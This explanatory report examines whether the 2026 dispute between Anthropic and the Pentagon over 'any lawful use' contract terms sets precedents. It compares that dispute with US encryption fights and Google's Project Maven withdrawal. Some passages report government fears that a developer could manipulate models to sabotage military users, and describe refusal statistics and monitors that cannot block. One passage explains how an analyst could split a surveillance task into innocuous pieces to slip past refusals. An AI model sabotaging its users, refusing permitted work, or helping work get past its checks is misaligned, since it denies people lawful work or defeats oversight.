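# Agreements between AI developers and national security agencies: do early disputes set lasting precedents?

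## How governments obtain AI for national security, and what counts as a precedent

Defence and intelligence agencies in the United States use general-purpose AI models that private companies build and also sell to the public. The most capable models at any given time, known as frontier models, come from a few developers, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Anthropic says national security agencies use Claude for work that includes intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Each developer has a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with its models, and usually makes that policy part of the contract.

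The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) wants an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. Anthropic refused to sign one without two exceptions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon moved to shut the company out of its supply chain. If a different developer objects to a different use next year, the outcome of this dispute could affect the next one through a court ruling, a contract clause that others copy, or the developer's guess about what happens to companies that refuse. It could also have no effect, because the officials, models and bargaining positions may all have changed by then.

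### Routes from developer to agency

How much a developer can object depends first on how the agency obtained the model. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, describes the common routes in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026).

| Route | Where the terms come from | How far the agency can change them |
|---|---|---|
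| Commercial purchase under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main contracting rulebook | The developer's standard terms, usage policy included | It can ask for wider rights, but the developer has to agree and often charges for them |
| AI features added to an existing software licence, such as Microsoft Copilot | The existing licence | Only by reopening the whole licence |
| Order through the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys centrally for civilian agencies | GSA's master agreement | Very little |
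| Fully negotiated contract under the same rulebook | Bargaining between the two sides | A great deal, but slowly |
| "Other transaction" agreement, used for research and prototypes outside the rulebook | Bargaining, with almost no default terms | As far as its leverage goes |

On this account, it is normal for a supplier to limit how the government uses its product. In a commercial purchase, those limits apply unless the agency negotiates them away. It is equally normal for an agency to decline a product whose terms it dislikes and buy another, and nobody disputes that the Pentagon may do so.

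The Pentagon used prototype agreements with the frontier developers. In July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* reports that the Pentagon committed only $1.9 million to OpenAI at signing. The agreements also cover more than software. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that reporters obtained through a lawsuit. The papers provide for briefings to the companies on military missions and threats, company advice on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and joint tabletop exercises. A February 2026 amendment lets OpenAI place engineers with military units, including the combatant commands that run operations.

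A developer's model can also reach the government through another company's product. In November 2024 Anthropic partnered with Palantir, which sells data-analysis platforms to the military, and Amazon, whose cloud hosts Palantir's system. Axios reported in *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) that agencies would use Claude within Palantir's platform. Companies like Palantir, which assemble other firms' technology into a system for the government, are called integrators. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that the developer's direct agreement with the government may not determine how soldiers use the model in the field, because a separate commercial agreement between the integrator and the developer may govern that use. Anthropic was in this position by late 2025, when it had a prototype agreement with the Pentagon and its model was running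 on classified networks through Palantir.

### Networks, hosting and visibility

The Pentagon grades its networks by how sensitive their information is. Impact Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled but unclassified information. Impact Level 6, the grade of the Palantir system, covers classified material up to one step below top secret (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Scientific American reported early in 2026 that Claude was, by public accounts, the first large language model inside classified systems, and that the other large developers had so far agreed terms only for unclassified ones. The Pentagon then announced agreements for classified deployment with eight companies on 1 May. Senator Warren's office lists them in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) and complains that the Pentagon had released almost nothing about the terms.

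Agreeing on terms and getting onto a network are separate steps, and getting onto a network can be slow. Anthropic's facility clearance for top secret work took 18 months of vetting. OpenAI signed an agreement covering classified networks in February 2026, but Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT was approved for unclassified work on 31 August, after months of security testing.

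Once a model is running on a government network, it matters who can host it, change it, and see what users do with it. Anthropic had very little power to do any of these. The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describe Claude Gov, a version for national security users that the Pentagon reached through partner platforms. A monitor inside Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic told an appeals court it had no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them. OpenAI describes a very different arrangement for its classified deployment, in which the model stays in the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers (separate programs that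 screen what users ask and what the model answers), and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved.

The government worried most about the supplier's power to change a model. A supplier that cannot change the current version still trains the next one, and government lawyers argued that Anthropic could manipulate models to undermine military use of classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Even without sabotage, ordinary commercial conduct can limit what a military can do, Wei and Shu (2026) argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, a conceptual paper without experiments. A supplier may build restrictions into the model, alter its behaviour in an update, withdraw the service, or leave the user unable to work out why the model suppressed an answer. They propose that the state own the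 software around the model, retain the right to keep or restore an older version, and be able to swap one supplier's model for another's.

### What could stop a request

Suppose an analyst at a defence agency asks a model to work out where several thousand residents of an American city sleep, work and worship, using phone location records that the agency bought from a data broker. This is close to the real disagreement, since Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) lists location records among the data that Anthropic did not want Claude to analyse in order to spy on Americans. Tom's Hardware's *Claude won't be allowed to engage in mass surveillance* observes that such records are scattered and often superficial, but that AI can assemble them into a cohesive profile. Five layers of constraint might stop the analyst.

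The first is law, because the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act bind the agency no matter what it has signed. But the agency's own lawyers interpret them first, and if they conclude that the agency may buy and search the file, the request goes through. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued to the Pentagon that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The government answers that a supplier should not be the one to act on this, because a private company that can rule out lawful uses is setting limits that nobody elected it to set. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

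An agency can also restrain itself by directive, as the Pentagon does for autonomous weapons in DoD Directive 3000.09. A directive that required senior approval for any bulk analysis of Americans' data would stop our analyst, or at least delay the work. But a department can rewrite its own directives, and in January 2026 the Pentagon was moving towards fewer restraints from suppliers, with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

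An "any lawful use" clause in the contract would add no further obstacle to the request, while an explicit ban on mass surveillance would make it a breach. The terms OpenAI announced in March 2026 fall somewhere between. They bar intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of US persons, and OpenAI added wording about commercially acquired personal information. Tillipman thinks the word "intentionally" could make the prohibition ineffective. If the analyst's stated task is to trace a foreign agent's contacts, and the work also reveals the movements of several thousand residents, the two sides could argue for months over whether anyone broke the agreement while the analyst has the profiles. Under an "other transaction" agreement, the developer has only the remedies it negotiated, because the statute that gives ordinary federal contractors a disputes process does not apply. The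 most drastic of those remedies, termination, comes after the system has already been used.

Developers write their own usage policies and sometimes adjust them for governments. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes contractual exceptions for selected agencies. By January 2026, the policy that applied to Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, which presumably includes mapping the lives of several thousand of them. Yet the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could neither enforce it by technical means nor see how the Pentagon used the model. The policy would stop an analyst only if the analyst, or someone else at the agency or the integrator, chose to follow it. A developer can also drop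 a policy on its own, as OpenAI did in 2024 with its ban on "military and warfare" use.

The last layer is the model's training, which can lead it to refuse requests. The government objects to these refusals because they happen at the moment of the request and need no cooperation from anyone in the agency. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks that government users requested. In one known episode, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A commander in the middle of an operation has less time to wait for a fix. Draft contract papers show that the Pentagon sought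 OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says it rejected the phrase, and both parties say the final contract does not include it.

Refusals are also poorly suited to this request. The file of device numbers and coordinates that the model receives may not show who bought it or whether anyone has authorised the search, and the analyst could split the work into innocuous-looking pieces. OpenAI's classifiers might catch a pattern across many requests that the model would miss in any single one. But if they block a lawful use, the published terms don't make clear whether the classifier or the "any lawful use" clause prevails.

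### How one dispute can shape the next

A dispute over any of these layers can affect later dealings in four ways.

- A legal precedent is a court decision that later courts must follow or will give weight to. Example: the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon deemed essential.
- A contract template is wording from one agreement that later agreements copy. Example: GSA drafted a clause for civilian contracts that takes over the Pentagon's "any lawful" language.
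- A general rule is a statute, regulation or directive that applies a dispute's outcome to everyone. Example: the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" from Anthropic in the fall of 2025, and in January 2026 Hegseth ordered the same term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.
- An expectation is a belief, formed by watching a past dispute, about how the other side will act next time. Example: a developer that saw what happened to Anthropic signs whatever the Pentagon sends.

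The categories overlap. GSA's clause would become a general rule if the agency adopted it for all civilian purchases. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) argues that the Pentagon buys so much technology that its contract requirements can become de facto rules well outside the military. A legal precedent is not always the most secure of the four. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the September decision, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to do so. Expectations are the hardest to study because they leave few written records. Anthropic's rehearing request rests partly on an expectation that the ruling puts American firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

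An early outcome can also last because it is hard to reverse, even if nobody treats it as authoritative. Social scientists call this path dependence, in which people keep to early choices even if they would choose differently when starting again. An agency that builds its work around one model takes on a switching cost, meaning the time, money and lost capability involved in replacing it. Early in 2026 ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that removing Claude from Pentagon systems would probably take at least three months, since operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed in and check that the replacements worked as expected. The removal took longer than three months. The order to stop using Claude came on 27 February, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described the classified migration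 as nearly finished in mid-September. The lock-in was real, but the Pentagon could still break it within about seven months once it had decided to accept the disruption.

Three tests help to distinguish a lasting precedent from a passing episode: whether later parties copied or cited the outcome, whether it survived a change of people, government or capability, and whether the same thing would have happened without the dispute. These tests apply equally to encryption in the 1970s and to Claude.

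Copying is the easiest to check, at least where the documents are public. GSA's draft meets this test immediately. Survival takes longer to judge, and little time has passed since the events of 2026. The same president and defense secretary were in office throughout, so only the models have changed much.

The counterfactual test is the one most likely to weaken a claim of precedent. In January, seven weeks before the break with Anthropic, Hegseth issued a memo that set a 180-day deadline for putting "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Every developer that wanted Pentagon work would have faced that demand in 2026 even if Anthropic had signed without objecting. The memo therefore explains the clause's presence in later contracts at least as well as the dispute does. The dispute may still explain why other developers argued so little, but showing that would require evidence from the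 negotiations, such as a draft in which a developer asked for an exception and then dropped it after 27 February.

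## Encryption: the US government against researchers and companies, 1977 to the present

Disputes over encryption go back almost fifty years, so they provide much more evidence for the three tests than the disputes over AI do. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, almost everyone in the United States who worked on it worked for the government. Then university researchers began to publish their own methods, and companies built them into products. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, feared losing intelligence, and police later feared losing wiretaps. Officials have asked researchers and companies to hold back or weaken encryption ever since.

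### Voluntary review of research papers

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to host a symposium with several papers on cryptography. He warned that publishing such work could expose the IEEE and the authors to prosecution under arms-export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The agency's new director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that Inman cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

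Martin Hellman of Stanford was one of the authors at risk. In 1976 he and Whitfield Diffie had published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), Stanford's lawyer concluded that publication was legal, but warned Hellman that the university couldn't go to jail for him if a court disagreed. Two of Hellman's students let him present their papers because the university could more easily defend a professor. The government took no action.

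The NSA had serious reasons to worry about open research. It could lead foreign governments to adopt ciphers that the agency could not break, or help them discover that their existing ones were weak. It could also shorten the useful lives of American code machines, which stayed in service for decades. Inman went to California to ask the researchers why they cared about encryption, since he thought only governments and drug dealers bought it. They told him that commercial computer systems would need it and that the government was not going to provide it. He still sought a law restricting cryptographic research, along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act, but an internal NSA history describes the bill as "dead on arrival".

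The NSA had to rely on persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education formed the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary scheme. An author would send a paper to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The NSA would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or accept the result. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about only two, both of which it settled with the authors.

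Both sides worried about the precedent. George Davida, the only member to dissent, thought the scheme could be a first step towards compulsory review. He had some reason to be wary, because in 1978 the Patent Office had placed a secrecy order on an encryption device he had invented and had lifted it only after protests. The NSA did not want a voluntary arrangement to set the pattern for the future, because it thought a "blockbuster" paper might one day slip through.

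Review never became compulsory. Researchers used the voluntary scheme for about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. A law review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, judged the scheme a failure. The scheme does best on the test of copying, since several scientific journals have tried something similar. But it had worked when the field had a few dozen researchers publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, and it did not survive the field's growth. It also does poorly on the counterfactual test, because researchers who could ignore the NSA would probably have published without any scheme. In 1977 alone, researchers at MIT received 7,000 requests for their report on RSA, a public-key system that now protects much of the internet's traffic.

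The NSA turned to grants and technical standards, where it had more leverage. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation that publishing the results of research that Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, had proposed would harm national security. The foundation funded Adleman anyway, but its award letter required him to report any results that might need to be classified and to withhold them for up to 60 days. MIT objected to the same wording in a grant for Ronald Rivest, another RSA inventor, and negotiated a version it could accept. These grant terms are the closest parallel to an AI contract in the encryption disputes, because the restriction came with government money and the recipient could negotiate it.

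### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative. According to Blaze (2011) in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, AT&T agreed to switch to the NSA's system and recalled its original devices, and in return the government agreed to buy a large number of the new ones.

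The NSA's system used a piece of hardware called the Clipper chip, which the government unveiled in April 1993. It combined a strong cipher with a way in for the police, through a method called key escrow:

1. Each chip has a serial number and its own secret "unit key". Two escrow agencies each hold one share of that key, and neither share is any use alone.
2. When two chips begin a call, they use a fresh 80-bit "session key" to encrypt the conversation.
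3. The sending chip encrypts a copy of the session key with its unit key. It adds its serial number and a 16-bit checksum (a short number for detecting errors), then encrypts the whole packet with a "family key" common to all the chips.
4. The receiving chip tests the checksum and will not decrypt anything until it has a valid packet.
5. Police with a wiretap capture both the call and the packet. They open the packet with the family key, read the serial number and take it to the escrow agencies. The two shares combine into the unit key, which unlocks the session key and so the conversation.

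In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, found a flaw in the fourth step, using a card that the NSA had given him to experiment with. The receiving chip doesn't have the sender's unit key, so it cannot check whether the packet contains the session key. It can test only the checksum, which has just 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random packets until the chip accepted one, and then use the NSA's strong cipher without giving police access. NIST (1994), the federal standards institute, replied that the system still met its basic objective. It added that no other technology offered both secure communications and lawful wiretaps, and that private users were free not to use the system.

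AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product with the Clipper chip. Blaze believes that Clipper would have failed even if he hadn't found the flaw, because it required special hardware when software could encrypt almost for free, and because a central database of keys would have attracted thieves. Criminals also had little reason to choose a system that the police had announced they could read. Under the counterfactual test, the public dispute over the flaw therefore contributed little to Clipper's failure.

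Only the government reused the idea behind Clipper, which it renamed "key recovery" and promoted until the end of the 1990s. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 proved much more durable. It made telephone carriers build wiretapping into their networks, but did not require them to decrypt messages for which they held no key. Apple relied on the law's limits in 2016.

### Export controls and the *Bernstein* case

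American companies could sell any encryption at home, but they needed a licence to sell it abroad because the law classed encryption as a munition. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain how this weakened encryption inside the United States too. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want the expense of two versions, so products sold at home usually had only the level of security allowed for export. A deal in 1992 gave quick export approval to certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing a key, and a personal computer of the time could crack a 40-bit key in about a month.

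The government was concerned mainly with its ability to gather foreign intelligence. A State Department official told the courts that the spread of encryption would help foreign targets hide information vital to national security. Diffie and Landau add that even weak encryption would be a problem if enough people used it, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to determine whether a message is worth recording.

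Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department told him that Snuffle was a munition. He sued in 1995 and won repeatedly, most importantly in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can directly control a computer. Two of the three judges replied that cryptographers use code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. They found that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment because officials could delay publication indefinitely, with no clear criteria and no review by a court. The third judge considered encryption code mainly a tool, since most people who export it want to encrypt things. He wrote that Bernstein should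 have challenged only the way the rules applied to him.

The opinion stood for less than five months. On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would relax the export rules, and on 30 September the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The new rules came out before any rehearing, and the case went back to the lower court, where a government lawyer promised that officials would not enforce several parts of the rules. The judge dismissed the case in 2003. She wrote that Bernstein could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement", according to his *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003). *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) accuses the government of softening its rules whenever a court looked ready to strike them down. A similar case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), did leave a legal precedent. The Sixth Circuit held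 that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that national security can outweigh that protection and left the lower court to weigh the two.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) greatly relaxed the controls. It let companies export encryption of any key length to private customers, usually after a technical review, and let programmers post open-source code if they notified the bureau. The government still required licences for many sales to foreign governments and kept its restrictions on seven states that it accused of supporting terrorism. An October rule in the Federal Register (2000) removed the distinction between government and private customers for certain destinations.

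Most of this would probably have happened without Bernstein. Online commerce needed strong encryption, and foreign competitors were ready to sell it. Export licensing was hard to apply to open-source programmers around the world. The Pentagon wanted secure commercial software for its own use, and could not expect companies to make it while the export rules discouraged them. When the administration acted in 1999, a bill to loosen the rules had already cleared five congressional committees. By changing the regulations itself, the administration kept discretion that a statute would have taken away.

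The settlement has also survived better than the earlier ones. A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the new administration nor anyone else in Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea. On the test of copying, the United States was partly following an example from abroad. The European Union freed most of its own encryption trade in June 2000, and Washington matched it in July.

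### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had a warrant to search an iPhone that one of them had used for work, and the county that owned the phone had consented. But the phone was locked with a passcode and might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the erasure, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work.

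The government compared Apple to a telephone company that the Supreme Court had required in 1977 to help with surveillance. iPhones accept only software that Apple has signed, so nobody else could comply with the order. The government also said that the request concerned a single phone and that Apple could keep the software on its own premises and destroy it afterwards. Officials thought this was a modest request to make of a very rich company, given the mass killing and the valid warrant.

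Apple replied that Congress had considered giving the government this power and had not done so. It estimated that complying would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, and said other investigators and governments would then demand the same. The FBI's director, James Comey, himself told Congress that a ruling would be instructive for other courts. Apple also argued that making its engineers write code amounted to compelled speech, citing *Junger* and an early ruling in *Bernstein*, both from the export disputes.

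No court settled whether the arguments were valid. The day before the hearing in March, the government announced that an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it had the data, and the judge cancelled the order at its request. In a drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge had refused a similar request, but the government dropped its appeal after someone supplied the passcode. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the head of one FBI unit had asked outside vendors for help only just before the government applied for the court order, and that one vendor was already close to a solution.

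So the dispute left no order for other courts to copy. Apple maintained its refusal under the next president, and in 2022 it extended strong encryption to most data in iCloud, its online storage service. The FBI still needed access, and in 2020 it asked Apple for help with another attacker's phones. If the vendor had been a few weeks slower, the case would probably have produced a decision and an appeal. Instead, other companies could see that Apple had publicly refused a court order without being penalized, which may have shaped their expectations more than any legal argument did.

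### The UK's demand

The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 specifically allows the Home Office to issue a technical capability notice, a secret order requiring a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. Investigators still need separate legal authority to read anyone's data, but the government argues that a warrant is of little use if the company has made itself unable to comply. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* notes that companies are barred from disclosing these notices, but the *Washington Post* revealed in February 2025 that Apple had received one.

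The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to iCloud data on users' devices, where Apple cannot reach them. A tribunal document reported by Computer Weekly, and based on assumed facts, describes a wider order covering all data that users store on iCloud. The order applied to customers worldwide. Apple refused to build a way in, but its refusal did not preserve the protection for British customers. Apple stopped offering the feature to new UK users on 24 February, according to FIPR (2025), a British group that studies information policy.

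Apple also challenged the demand at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases. The United States objected too, and announced in August 2025 that the UK had agreed to drop the demand, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. The Home Office issued a new notice within months. EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, argued that limiting the new version to British users made it no better. Apple's first case was dismissed, and it filed a second complaint in July 2026, according to CyberInsider's *Apple challenges new UK demand to access encrypted iCloud data*.

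On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. According to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, this ended almost two years of official refusal to acknowledge the notice. The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. A hearing is expected in the first half of 2027, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), which also reports that in late November users outside the UK could still turn the feature on.

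### Why the demand kept returning

None of the American settlements decided whether a government can make a company provide access to encrypted data. The IEEE symposium went ahead without a prosecution, buyers ignored Clipper, and the *Bernstein* and Apple cases ended before a higher court could issue a lasting ruling. Each time, officials lost one tool and looked for another. According to Diffie and Landau, the first such shift came when the NSA could not control research and found that it could still control products through export rules.

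Changes in technology also reopened questions that had seemed settled. Police could accept the relaxation of 2000 because encryption protected messages in transit, while readable copies usually sat on a computer somewhere. According to official figures cited by Blaze, investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases in 2010, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. In 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones in a way that even Apple could not undo, which made readable copies harder to find. The terms set in 2000 had not changed, but they now hindered police much more than before.

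Open publication and strong encryption by default both lasted, more because of path dependence than because of any agreement. Banks, shops, phone makers and governments came to rely on encryption, and in 2014 Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that, if he faced the decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make it available. A government also cannot recall mathematics once people have published it, although the mathematics can fail, as Anthropic and OpenAI showed in December 2026 when they disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

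### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A frontier model hosted by its developer is much easier to control than a cipher. Anyone who read Hellman's paper could build on it, and punishing Hellman would not have removed it from libraries. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Outsiders cannot rebuild the model without vast computing power, and the developer can alter or withdraw it. A government that persuades one developer therefore gains a degree of control over the model that no single cryptographer could have given the NSA over a cipher. Models with published weights are closer to encryption, since other people can keep running them whatever the developer later agrees to.

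In the encryption disputes, the government wanted to weaken products that other people used, which gave banks, software firms and privacy groups reasons to side with the companies. The Pentagon wants to use the AI models itself, so a company that uses Claude to write software loses nothing obvious if the Pentagon gets an "any lawful use" clause, and has less reason to lobby against it.

Apple's position in 2016 was closest to an AI developer's, because the FBI needed software that only Apple could sign. But the FBI eventually got into the phone without Apple, using another vendor's method. The Pentagon can similarly do without a particular AI developer if a rival offers a good enough model on looser terms.

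## Google and Project Maven: the 2018 refusal and what became of it

In June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided to stop helping the Pentagon analyse drone video for a programme called Project Maven. It also published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. The Pentagon found other suppliers for Maven and used the programme's software in a war against Iran in 2026. Google dropped its list in 2025 and agreed the following year to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

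### What Google supplied

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded Maven in April 2017. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), argued that the military had to adopt AI much faster to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries". Maven's first task was to help analysts in the campaign against Islamic State, who had far more drone video than they could watch.

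Maven used computer vision, in which software learns to recognise objects in images. People labelled vehicles and other objects in many thousands of images, and a model trained on those labels could then find similar objects in new video and alert an analyst. The Pentagon wanted Maven to recognise up to 38 categories of object, according to *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo article by Conger and Cameron that revealed Google's role in March 2018.

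Google told Gizmodo that it was providing tools from its open-source machine-learning software, TensorFlow, for use on unclassified data. It said the system would flag images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Internal records show that Google was more closely involved than this suggests. According to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), engineers worked continually with the military to improve the product, and a team visited an Air Force base to meet the analysts who would use it. In a timeline, the company mentioned detecting, classifying and, to a limited extent, tracking objects, and said it was considering "more challenging use-cases".

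Google had signed the contract in September 2017 through another company, ECS Federal, on terms that barred press releases unless both sides agreed. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. According to internal emails, Google's share was $15 million over 18 months, and the work was expected to grow to $250 million a year. The emails also linked Maven to a much larger cloud contract that Google hoped to win. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues about what would happen if the media decided that Google was secretly building AI weapons.

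### The protest and the AI Principles

Most employees learned of the contract from a post on an internal mailing list, shortly before the Gizmodo article. Employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". More than 4,000 employees signed the letter, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

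In their letter, the employees anticipated the objection that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part. They replied that this made the work no less risky for Google, whose history and direct reach into billions of lives set it apart (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018). They argued about how Google should behave and did not claim that its withdrawal would stop Maven.

On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Six days later Google published its AI Principles, which listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

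1. Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm. Where the risk was material, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks".
2. Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
3. Tools for collecting or using information in surveillance that breaks "internationally accepted norms".
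4. Anything built for a purpose that conflicts with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Google added that it would continue to work with the military in other areas, such as cyber security, training and search and rescue.

This list may not have ruled out Maven. Injury isn't the principal purpose of software that marks vehicles in a video, although an analyst could use the result to choose a target. The surveillance exclusion depended on norms that Google did not define. Under the principles, reviewers would also consider whether a technology was "unique or more generally available", which could favour work that competitors were able to do anyway. In a separate statement, Google said only that it would honour the existing contract and would not pursue further work on Maven. Google warned in a later edition of its *AI Principles* that the list of exclusions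 "may evolve".

In October 2018 Google also withdrew from bidding for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit the AI Principles and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract, according to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*. It also disliked the Pentagon's plan to choose a single winner. Google withdrew four days before bids were due, according to Detrick (2018) in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*. Edwards (2018) reported that a Google executive said the company was still "heavily pursuing" Pentagon contracts that used several cloud suppliers. Google might well have bid with different terms and the right certifications, so its withdrawal is weak evidence that the principles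 cost it business.

### Maven without Google

The Pentagon had nine months to prepare for Google's departure. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which a Google executive said that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computing service. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new supplier. Google therefore stopped developing image recognition for Maven but continued to rent out computers for it.

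Google's algorithms also outlasted its contract. Kraus (2026) says in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about Maven, that the military used them in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and that a different company then maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended its work on Maven. This acquisition, rather than the protest, took Google's algorithms out of use.

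Maven had other suppliers by then. Public records show that Amazon and Microsoft received at least $50 million for their work on it, according to *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023). The Next Web reported in December 2019 that Palantir was working on drone video as well. Poulson doubts the usual account that Palantir and the weapons company Anduril "took over" from Google, because the records don't show how much work Amazon and Microsoft continued to do. Palantir's main contribution was the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines detections, video and other intelligence.

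An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described Maven as a remarkable success that military users praised. But Manson reports that special operators in Somalia disconnected the first version because it was useless to them, and that even after it improved, more than half of its detections were wrong. Maven became much more important after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when a US Army corps used it to send Ukraine the locations of possible targets, up to 267 in a day. All the US armed services now use Maven, NATO acquired its own version in 2025, and by early 2026 the system included Anthropic's Claude.

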